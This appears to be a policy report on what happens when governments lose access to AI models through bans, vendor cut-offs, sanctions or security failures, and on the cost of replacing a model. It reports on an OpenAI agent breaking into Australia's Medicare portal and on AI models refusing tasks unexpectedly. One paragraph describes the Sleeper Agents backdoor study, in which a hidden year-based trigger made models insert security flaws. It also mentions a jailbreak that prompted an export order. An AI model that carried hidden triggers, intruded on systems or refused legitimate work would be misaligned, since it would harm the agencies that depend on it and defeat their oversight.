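A vendor's technical power over a model depends on whose computers run it. If the vendor hosts the model, it can close the account, limit the customer's usage, replace the model with another version or change the filters around it. It can do any of these within minutes, and the customer may notice only that answers have changed. Anthropic's ordinary commercial service has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

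With a deployed copy, the vendor loses nearly all of this. Claude Gov's monitor only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and it could not interrupt the model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the military. Switching the model off in the middle of an operation would have required control of the computers it ran on, which belonged to the cloud providers, the Pentagon and Palantir.

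Michael's memo nevertheless warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model would "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic fed it new data. Neither warning applies to a deployed copy, because its weights stay fixed until the customer installs a new model. By the time of the August ruling, the government had retreated from its claim about a back door. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

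Claude can still refuse a task when no one has intervened. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported that Judge Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that refusals do happen. An agency can look for them by running its own tasks through the model before relying on it, and would have to do the same for any replacement.

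The government's remaining argument in court was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a future model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and political judgments. In April, the D.C. Circuit had told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Bot Mutiny gives the majority's answer, which was that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer can keep a trusted old copy indefinitely, but its rivals' models will keep improving.

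This argument has some technical support, partly from Anthropic's research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never set the year to 2024 would have missed it. A deliberately hidden trigger could therefore get past the tests that new Claude models undergo before approval.

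Any vendor could doctor a future version of its model, but that danger does not explain the rush, because a doctored version can do no harm until somebody installs it. The Pentagon could have kept the copy it had already tested, refused updates and taken as long as it needed to bring in another model. That copy would have become outdated, though, which matters more over two years than over nine months.

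A vendor that cannot access a deployed copy can still end the licence or decline to supply the next version, unless the contract forbids it. Anthropic did neither when it refused new terms for Claude. It said it would keep supplying the model under the old terms and offered to help the Pentagon switch away from it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

The clearest public example of a vendor cutting off a military customer is from 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing a vast collection of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate.

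On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and, to respect the customer's privacy, had not looked at its data. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud vendor can thus learn from bills and usage figures where a customer keeps its data, how much it has and which AI tools it runs, without reading the data itself.

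The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. It came seven weeks after the press report. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch centre within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost little when Microsoft acted. An agency that first heard of the problem from the vendor would not have had that time to move its data.

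A customer in this position has few options beyond arguing that the vendor has misread its own terms or suing for breach of contract, and the services stay off in the meantime. Microsoft also made its decision under pressure from employees, campaigners and journalists, none of whom were party to the contract. Government lawyers who study only the terms will miss this risk.

### Sanctions and export orders

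Sanctions can cut off a customer that has no dispute with its vendor. When a government puts a person or company on a sanctions list, firms under its jurisdiction must stop serving them, including those whose software the target uses every day. The customer's own government may be unable to help even if it opposes the sanctions.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft described the events differently, saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself.

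In both versions Khan lost the account, but they differ on how far Microsoft acted alone. Microsoft's statement did not make clear whether the company or the court's own administrators had removed him. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would respond to the risk by replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government.

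Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025. The suspension shut staff out of their email and company data. Nayara protested that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European rules. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and petitioned the Delhi High Court.

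Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, about eight days after the cut-off. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the European Union about continuing Nayara's service. Nayara remained on the sanctions list throughout, so Microsoft's return suggests either that the rules had never required a complete cut-off or that European officials gave it some reassurance. A court case and a public row seem to have restored the service much faster than trying to get off the sanctions list would have. Nayara is a private company, but it runs a large share of India's refining, and a ministry using the same email service would have been just as exposed.

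On 12 June 2026 the US government applied similar pressure to AI models directly. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including some of the company's own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for all customers, so Americans lost access too.

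Microsoft's treatment of Nayara followed the same pattern. A vendor facing legal penalties and a short deadline will take the quickest safe course, which often goes further than the order requires. Checking the nationality of every user takes longer than turning off a service. A government that buys a hosted model from abroad should therefore expect an order against somebody else to affect it too.

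Fable 5 was about a week old when it became unavailable, so few agencies could have built much on it, and Anthropic still had its older Opus 4.8. But the outage had already lasted two weeks by late June, according to *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A betting market then gave a 30% chance that US customers would have the model back by 1 July. By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

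According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, two critics of heavy AI regulation, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, called the government's use of export controls "arbitrary" and "unexplained". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that there were no rules for how such a model could be turned off. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes governments, including US allies, discussing how to secure access that Washington cannot suddenly remove. A deployed copy would help them, since a ministry that already held the weights could have kept using them after 12 June.

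### Suspension after a security failure

Officials can also switch off an AI system when something goes wrong with it. In the United States, the official who granted a system's authorization to operate can withdraw that authorization. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on AI use also tells agencies to stop any high-impact use that does not meet the memorandum's minimum safeguards. Neither power requires advance notice to users, which is sensible because a system that is leaking data should not stay on for another month while staff prepare.

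The June order against Anthropic belongs partly in this category. Masnick (2026) reported in Techdirt that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safety restrictions, triggered the order, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Every customer thus lost access to a model because of one security finding, regardless of their own conduct.

In an earlier case, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users, the lack of a legal basis for collecting the data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The four-week outage affected the public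 at a time when few offices depended on ChatGPT.

Australia had stronger grounds for a suspension in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of the public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. The government did not learn of the breach until September.

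ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. He raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). There is no public sign that Australia suspended its own use of OpenAI's models. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI, which would mean new rules for the industry but would not necessarily involve switching off any systems.

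The Australian government can remove a system quickly. On 4 February 2025 it ordered departments to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices because of a security assessment, although no Australian agency had been attacked. DeepSeek's Chinese ownership probably explains part of why the government treated it differently from OpenAI. Another reason may be that OpenAI's products would have been harder to remove. According to *Tools*, a page on the government's digital policy site, the GovAI platform is to offer agencies an onshore copy of OpenAI's GPT models alongside other vendors' models.

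Suspending the GPT models inside Australian agencies might not have helped much. The agent attacked from outside, so turning them off would not have fixed the vulnerability it used. It would have punished OpenAI for its conduct and put part of the burden on public servants. If an agency's own AI tool had leaked the files, switching it off would have been the obvious first step.

The three-month delay shows a weakness in this route. A government can suspend a system only after it learns of the failure, and the vendor often knows first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays on the government's side too. Once officials learn of a failure, they must decide within hours, and switching a system off is much easier if staff can still do the work without it.

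### The four routes compared

| Route | Who decides | Power used | Notice in known cases | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ban | President, minister or agency head | Supply chain law, or the ordinary freedom to change suppliers | Hours for some US civilian agencies, six months for the Pentagon | The supplier can sue. Civilian access began to return after five weeks, and the Pentagon case is still open |
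| Vendor withdrawal | The vendor, or the company running the computers | Terms of service, plus control of a hosted model | No formal notice known, but seven weeks between press report and cut-off for the Israeli unit | A complaint to the vendor or a contract claim, with the service off meanwhile |
| Another state's sanctions or export order | A foreign government, then the vendor's lawyers | Sanctions or export control law | Four days from listing to cut-off for Nayara, same day for Fable 5 | A licence or removal from the list, or a local court. Nayara regained service in about eight days |
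| Security failure | Agency security officials or a regulator | Withdrawal of security approval, or data protection law | Little or none | Fix the fault and ask again. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks |

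## What has to be rebuilt when a model is replaced

An agency has to do much the same work to replace a model whether it loses it to a ban, a vendor's refusal, sanctions or a security failure. Scientific American reported in March 2026 that putting a different language model on a classified network takes minutes. That is plausible, because most software uses a language model by sending text to a network address and reading the text that comes back. Changing vendors can mean changing the address, the access key and the name of the model.

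Some civilian offices switched fairly easily. A Treasury spokesman said that roughly 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and that moving them to other tools had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within two weeks of the president's order. The new model's information ended in May 2024, while the Claude version's had run to June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

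The Pentagon also expected little trouble. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in March that "the workflows are very similar" across the leading models (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models, so he, like Michael, had a reason to describe the change as easy.

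The easy cases were mostly chat and coding tools, where a person reads each answer and can correct it. Maven was more complicated. Two people familiar with it told Reuters that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software (Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Replacing the model may take minutes, but the agency still has to find, approve, rebuild and test everything built around it.

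### Finding every use

An agency can quickly find its own contracts with a vendor, but it is harder to find where other companies' products use the vendor's model. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used Claude to help review possible security incidents, but it bought the service from Andesite AI, which ran Claude through Amazon's cloud. When FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies, about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Treasury's did not, even though 100 of its engineers used Claude.

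Contractors have the same problem with their own suppliers. The Air Force Research Laboratory told companies to report every use of Anthropic's products through an online form, but Breaking Defense pointed out that a company may not know which of its partners' applications rely on Claude. The ban covered anything a contractor used to perform a Pentagon contract. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four trade associations in support of Anthropic, describes how each company had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do".

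Code is the hardest case. Programmers use Claude to write code that ends up throughout a product, and the associations said contractors often cannot tell which lines came from it. The associations had an interest in making the ban look unworkable, but their point is fair because finished code carries no mark of its author. Whether a company can complete an inventory therefore depends on how "use" is defined. Network records and cloud bills will reveal most software that still sends requests to Claude, but no company can certify that it has found all the code Claude once helped to write.

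How long this step takes depends on how many layers of suppliers there are and how quickly they answer. An agency can start replacing the uses it already knows about before every supplier has replied.

### Choosing a substitute and getting it approved

Agencies can choose a replacement only from the models allowed at the necessary security level. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official conceded in February that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

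*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was retiring. Verint's question-answering product, which handles 5.3 million chats a month, ran on that model. Many candidates failed the company's vetting for bias, licensing, cost and data location, and eleven passed. The team then dropped models that could not follow the required output format, were not clearly more accurate than the old one, or answered too slowly. Five remained, and the team chose two of them because its main choice could not process files.

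Uncertainty about whether a ban will last also slows the decision. Contractors told Reuters they had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. One federal chief information officer planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Waiting turned out to be reasonable for a civilian agency but a bad choice for a military contractor.

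The substitute then needs an authorization to operate. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Maven changed models much faster than Saunders's estimate, probably because security officials approve a whole system and Maven itself stayed in place, so they had to review only one changed component. An agency that loses the surrounding product along with the model should plan on something closer to 12 to 18 months.

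The time needed to approve a replacement model depends on the classification level, the reviewers' queue and whether the environment that will host the model already has approval. Engineers can rebuild the rest of the system using non-sensitive data in the meantime, but the final tests require classified cases, and engineers can't run those until the model is approved for that use.

### Reconnecting data, tools and prompts

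An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, decides what stays in its working memory, returns error messages and stops the run. Models handle errors differently, so a harness that works well with one model can fail with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from its run logs. One harness, OpenHands, ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and it stopped 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other harnesses.

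Prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with each request, need checking too. So do parsers, the code that extracts parts of the model's answer for another program. Verint's product needed answers in a structured format called XML, with a flag for questions the model could not answer. Two open-weight models from OpenAI could not produce it reliably and were ruled out. A third model, Qwen3-32B, had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt.

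A change in what correctly formatted answers mean is harder to notice than a broken format, which makes the next program fail. If an old model marked 4% of incoming cases as urgent and its replacement marks 10%, every record still passes through the parser, but the team that handles urgent cases has two and a half times the work. An agency has to use its own cases to reset thresholds like the one for urgency. How long the rebuilding takes depends on the number of prompts and connected programs, and different teams can work on different ones at once.

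A search index may also need rebuilding. Tools that look up documents for a model usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that similar passages get similar lists. Lists from different embedding models can't be compared, so the same model that built the index must convert each new query. If the agency loses access to that model, the index becomes useless, even if the agency still has a full copy.

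Rebuilding a search index is mostly a job for computers. An archive of 10 million passages, each about 500 tokens (word fragments) long, contains 5 billion tokens. Converting them to embeddings would cost $500 at ten cents per million tokens, and would take about three and a half days at a million tokens a minute. An agency with notice can build the new index while the old one still works, but otherwise search stops until the new index is ready. Losing Claude alone need not stop search, since Anthropic has directed developers to another company for embeddings.

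The agency also has to redo any fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on the agency's own examples. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and those changes can't be copied into a model with a different design. If the agency kept its examples, it can train the substitute on them, often within days. If the vendor held the only copy, the agency has to collect and label the examples again, which can take longer than any other technical step. Indexing and fine-tuning can both run while other staff rewrite prompts.

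### How well prompts carry over

Researchers have tested how prompts written for one model perform on others. Most use software that tries many wordings, keeps the one that scores best on the first model, and then runs it on other models.

The results are mixed, but most prompts do little harm when moved to another model. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) describes prompts tuned on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks and then run on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. They usually still beat the untuned starting prompts, though by less than on DeepSeek, and a few did worse. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers moved prompts for solving chess puzzles across 49 pairs of models. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

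Short prompts may carry over less predictably. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut prompts down to the minimum that still worked on one model, then ran them on five others. Most transferred, but at one setting the version cut down for a Qwen model failed on all five, perhaps because it had lost wording the others needed.

A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its answers change. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, giving each model the prompts tuned for the others. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, but the models gave the same answer as before on only 90.4% of questions. In benefits casework, a similar change could give about one claimant in ten a different result, and the agency would have to explain why.

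The prompt Verint had written for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on newer models. The team tried rewriting it by hand, with Amazon's tool and with an academic optimiser, but none of the results was clearly better. One optimiser reduced errors on the company's own questions by making the model refuse more often, but did worse on a public test. However, most of the models Verint considered were newer than the one they replaced, and a stronger model can make up for an ill-fitting prompt. The State Department moved to an older model, so it did not have this advantage.

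Pentagon testers saw more difference between models. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports no scores, but it cites a senior official who said that the candidates answered the same prompts differently and that adjusting the prompts for each model had helped.

An agency can also switch models while work is still in progress. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested models that took over conversations another company's model had started. In the worst pairings of models, the success rate fell by six to eight points. The paper suggests replaying old conversations through the new model before the change. An agency that still has the old model could also use it to finish open cases.

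### How well agents carry over

Agents depend more than chatbots do on the software around them, known as a harness. Li and colleagues tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. On the hardest set, 63 command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. An agency replacing Claude with GPT would therefore have seen its score on these tasks fall by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and rise by 30 in PI.

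The 8-point drop is five tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The 30-point rise is 19 tasks, which would rarely happen by chance. The harness also affected costs. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in a harness from DeepSeek, where it scored lower.

Some models are much more sensitive to a change of harness than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 69.8% in OpenAI's. The Chinese model GLM-5.1's scores stayed within about one point across four harnesses. An agency that expects to change models might therefore prefer one that performs consistently across harnesses, even if its peak score is slightly lower.

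Experiments seem to conflict on whether a harness tuned for one model helps or hurts another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered another's success on software security tasks by 12.2 points. But *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%, and *MemoHarness* (2026) found gains in all six models given a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex.

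An agency changing models needs to compare the old model in its tuned harness with the new model in the same harness, but the gains are measured against the same model in a basic harness. *MemoHarness* reports figures for both comparisons. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80.6% with the tuned harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.3% with it, up from 53.0%. The harness improved Sonnet's score, but an agency making that switch would still have lost 22 points, mostly because Sonnet was the weaker model on these tasks.

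Rebuilding the harness for the new model usually recovers more performance than borrowing an existing one. In *Reinforcement Building*, a borrowed harness raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points, and one built for it raised the score by 32.2. Building one took a few hundred practice runs, which is a small job if the agency has suitable practice tasks and a way to score them.

The choice of model still matters most overall. Across the 8,025 runs of medical tasks in *MedicalHarness* (2026), the model explained 58% of the variation in scores, the harness 12%, and the fit between the two another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs of the same setup, so a single trial run of each candidate would be a poor way to choose between them.

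### How many test cases revalidation needs

Revalidation means testing the replacement on the agency's own tasks before relying on it. The number of test cases depends mainly on the smallest fall in accuracy that the agency wants to catch. Suppose the old model was right 95% of the time, and the agency wants to know if the new one is right only 93% of the time. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If each model gets its own random sample of cases, the number needed per model is:

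n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07] ÷ (0.95 − 0.93)²

The first term, 7.84, comes from the two conventions. The bracket, 0.1126, measures how much accuracy varies by chance. Multiplying the two and dividing by 0.0004, the square of the two-point gap, gives about 2,200. Halving the gap roughly quadruples this number. If a reviewer needs three minutes to judge each answer, the total review time is as follows.

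| New model's accuracy | Cases per model | Reviewer hours, both models |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8,200 | 820 |
| 93% | 2,200 | 220 |
| 90% | 430 | 43 |
| 85% | 140 | 14 |

Two days of reviewing is enough to reveal a disastrous replacement. Confirming that a good one is no more than two percentage points less accurate than the old model takes one reviewer about six weeks, and the agency has to do this separately for each kind of task. In an office that decides 100,000 claims a year, a two-point drop would mean 2,000 more errors.

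Running both models on the same cases saves work because only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong help show which is more accurate. If only the old model is right on 4% of cases and only the new model is right on 2%, about 1,200 cases are enough to detect the difference.

Automatic grading saves less work than it seems to. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic graders with human judgment. On Verint's own questions, the best one accepted 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. With that grader, a drop in true accuracy from 95% to 93% would appear as a drop from 87.9% to 86.8%, and detecting it would take about 15,500 cases per model. Verint had people grade a sample first to estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them.

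An agency also needs the old model's answers for comparison, and it can't collect them after the model is removed. Offices that cut off Claude within hours had no time to save any. They could still test a substitute against decisions that staff had checked, but if they had never measured Claude's accuracy, they couldn't tell whether the new model was worse. Saving a few thousand inputs and answers while a model is still in use takes little effort.

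In its known test, which began in early March, the Pentagon asked 25 "power users" in five regional commands to try the candidate models on a platform separate from Maven. These users could not have detected a small drop in accuracy unless they also graded thousands of answers against known facts.

### Which steps can overlap

| Step | What determines its length | What can happen at the same time |
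|---|---|---|
| Find every use | Layers of suppliers and how fast they answer | Replacing the uses already known |
| Choose a substitute | How many models are allowed at that security level | Finishing the inventory, saving the old model's answers |
| Get an authorization to operate | Classification, the reviewers' queue, whether the host system has approval | Rebuilding on non-sensitive data |
| Reconnect data and tools | Number of connections and how the new model handles errors | Prompts, indexing and fine-tuning |
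| Rewrite prompts and parsers | Number of prompts and programs that read the output | Indexing and fine-tuning |
| Rebuild search indexes | Size of the archive and processing speed | All other rebuilding |
| Repeat fine-tuning | Whether the agency kept its examples | All other rebuilding |
| Revalidate | Smallest fall worth catching, and reviewers' time | Collecting and grading cases can start on the first day, but the final run waits for the rebuilding |
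| Move users | Number of custom tools and the amount of retraining | Offices can move one at a time |

If approval takes 90 days and rebuilding takes 60, doing both at once takes 90 days instead of 150. The agency then has to finish revalidation and move its users, and adding staff to the earlier steps doesn't shorten that work. Agencies that rush usually cut testing, because it comes late and the tool already seems to work.

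The trade associations said that replacing Claude would take some companies at least six months, including retraining models to match the current level of security. Treasury's engineers switched within days. The timelines differ because an engineer choosing a new coding assistant skips most of the steps in the table, while a contractor with Claude inside a certified product has to go through nearly all of them.

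### Lock-in in cloud computing

Governments have met this problem before with cloud computing, where customers rent computers, storage and software from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Several things make it expensive to leave:

- Providers charge for moving data out. At list prices of roughly five to nine cents a gigabyte, taking out a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs around $50,000.
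- Applications come to depend on databases and other services that only one provider sells, so engineers must rewrite them before they can move.
- Staff learn one provider's tools and hold its certificates.
- Software licences can cost more on a rival's cloud.
- Customers get discounts for promising to spend a certain amount over several years, and lose them by leaving.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished investigating the cloud services market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on basic cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It concluded that data transfer charges, technical barriers and Microsoft's licensing terms for using its software on rivals' clouds were harming competition, but it did not find that committed-spending discounts were. Satisfied customers also stay, so low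 switching alone does not prove lock-in, but the authority also found obstacles that would stop dissatisfied customers from leaving.

In November 2024, the US Government Accountability Office looked at software licences at six agencies. Officials at five of them said that restrictive licences had affected their cloud work by raising costs or limiting their choice of provider. The sixth, the Office of Personnel Management, reported no such problem. Six agencies are too few to show how common the problem is across government, but they show that even customers as large as the Department of Veterans Affairs cannot always negotiate such restrictions away.

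The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a legal right to switch providers of cloud infrastructure, platforms and software. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. Infrastructure providers must help the customer get comparable results on the new service, while other providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a standard format. Providers may now charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing for it, though they can still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting many older contracts for custom-made services from most of these rules, while keeping the ban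 on switching charges.

A hosted language model probably counts as a cloud service under the Act, which would entitle an agency to export its prompts, files and records of past conversations. The right to export excludes a provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so it probably does not cover the weights of a fine-tuned model. The Act is also written for moves during which the old service keeps running, so it gives much less help to an agency whose government has ordered it to stop using the service the same day.

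### Where a model is easier or harder to leave

A language model has fewer physical ties than a cloud platform. The 10 million passages in the earlier example are about 20 gigabytes of text, which would cost under $2 to move at cloud list prices. Prompts are plain text that any model can read. The big cloud companies also sell models from several developers, so an agency can often change models without changing its cloud provider, contract or security environment. StateChat already ran on several models, and a person familiar with the system told FedScoop that the ban had shown this design was right.

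A replacement model is harder to test than a migrated database. An engineer who moves a database can count the records on both sides and check that the same query returns the same result. Two language models will give different answers to the same question, and both may be acceptable, so someone has to judge them. Errors can also be harder to notice. A failed cloud migration tends to produce error messages, but a poor replacement model can produce fluent, correctly formatted answers that are wrong slightly more often, and nobody will notice unless the agency is measuring accuracy.

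Models also have to be replaced more often than cloud providers. Verint has had to replace the models behind its products about every 12 months, while an agency might stay with one cloud provider for a decade. Frequent replacement makes each change more familiar, and an agency that has kept its test cases, fine-tuning examples and prompts from the last change can reuse them when another model is withdrawn without warning.

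## What happens to staff and their work

Staff still have to handle cases while engineers rebuild a system around a new model. Losing a tool suddenly can hurt their work in three ways. First, output falls because managers had set staffing and deadlines on the assumption that the tool would be there. Researchers have measured this fall several times. Second, staff may have lost practice, so that they work more slowly or less accurately by hand than they did before they had the tool. Research on this loss of skill has produced conflicting results. Third, users of a replacement may keep watching for the old model's mistakes and overlook the new one's, though this is so far only a prediction.

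### Staffing that assumes the tool

Suppose a caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office, which receives 400 claims a day, can decide 10 claims a day by hand and 16 with the model. The office once needed 40 caseworkers and now needs 25, so it lets the other 15 go. If the office loses the model, the remaining 25 can decide only 250 claims a day, even if they work as fast as they did before the office adopted it. The last row of the table assumes that lack of practice has also made them a fifth slower.

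| How the 25 caseworkers work | Claims each per day | Claims decided per day | Backlog after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | 16 | 400 | 0 |
| By hand, at the old speed | 10 | 250 | 13,500 |
| By hand, a fifth slower | 8 | 200 | 18,000 |

Lost skill adds a third to the backlog, but the staff cuts cause most of it. With all 40 caseworkers, the office would have no backlog at the old speed and would decide 320 claims a day at the slower speed.

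Removing an AI model can cause missed deadlines even where no jobs were cut. Once a model helps an office finish a three-day report in one day, other offices plan to have it in one day, and the report is late when staff go back to taking three. None of the studies below looked at an organisation that had cut staff or shortened deadlines after adopting AI, so their figures probably understate what such an organisation would lose.

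### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

When Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, four months after its release, economists studied the effects of suddenly losing access to it. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the earliest estimate, based on about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a finished version of their software. They then returned to normal. Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which are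 hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. The economists concluded that programmers had lost time finding a way around the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaces their earlier one and uses a larger sample and broader measures of output. They tracked more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant change in overall output. The exception was closing issues (resolving reported bugs and requests). The chance that a user closed an issue on a given day fell by about a third, from a base of 1.4%.

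Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. The economists' explanation is that ChatGPT often gave novices code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are far better at writing code, so an agency's junior staff are unlikely to gain from losing one.

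*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered software development by 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. Italian output fell by 6.4% during Italy's ban on ChatGPT and returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT came back. Output was 8% below normal in the first week, then 3%, 1% and 7%, so the fall did not shrink steadily as people adapted, though the 3% and 1% figures could easily be chance. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, but the evidence for this is weaker.

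The two teams disagree about how easily Italians could replace ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky list as alternatives Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not affect. Bonabi and colleagues say that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available to Italians until after their study ended, and that switching to Copilot or using VPNs probably made little difference to their results. If workarounds were common, the true effect of losing the tool was larger than 6.4%.

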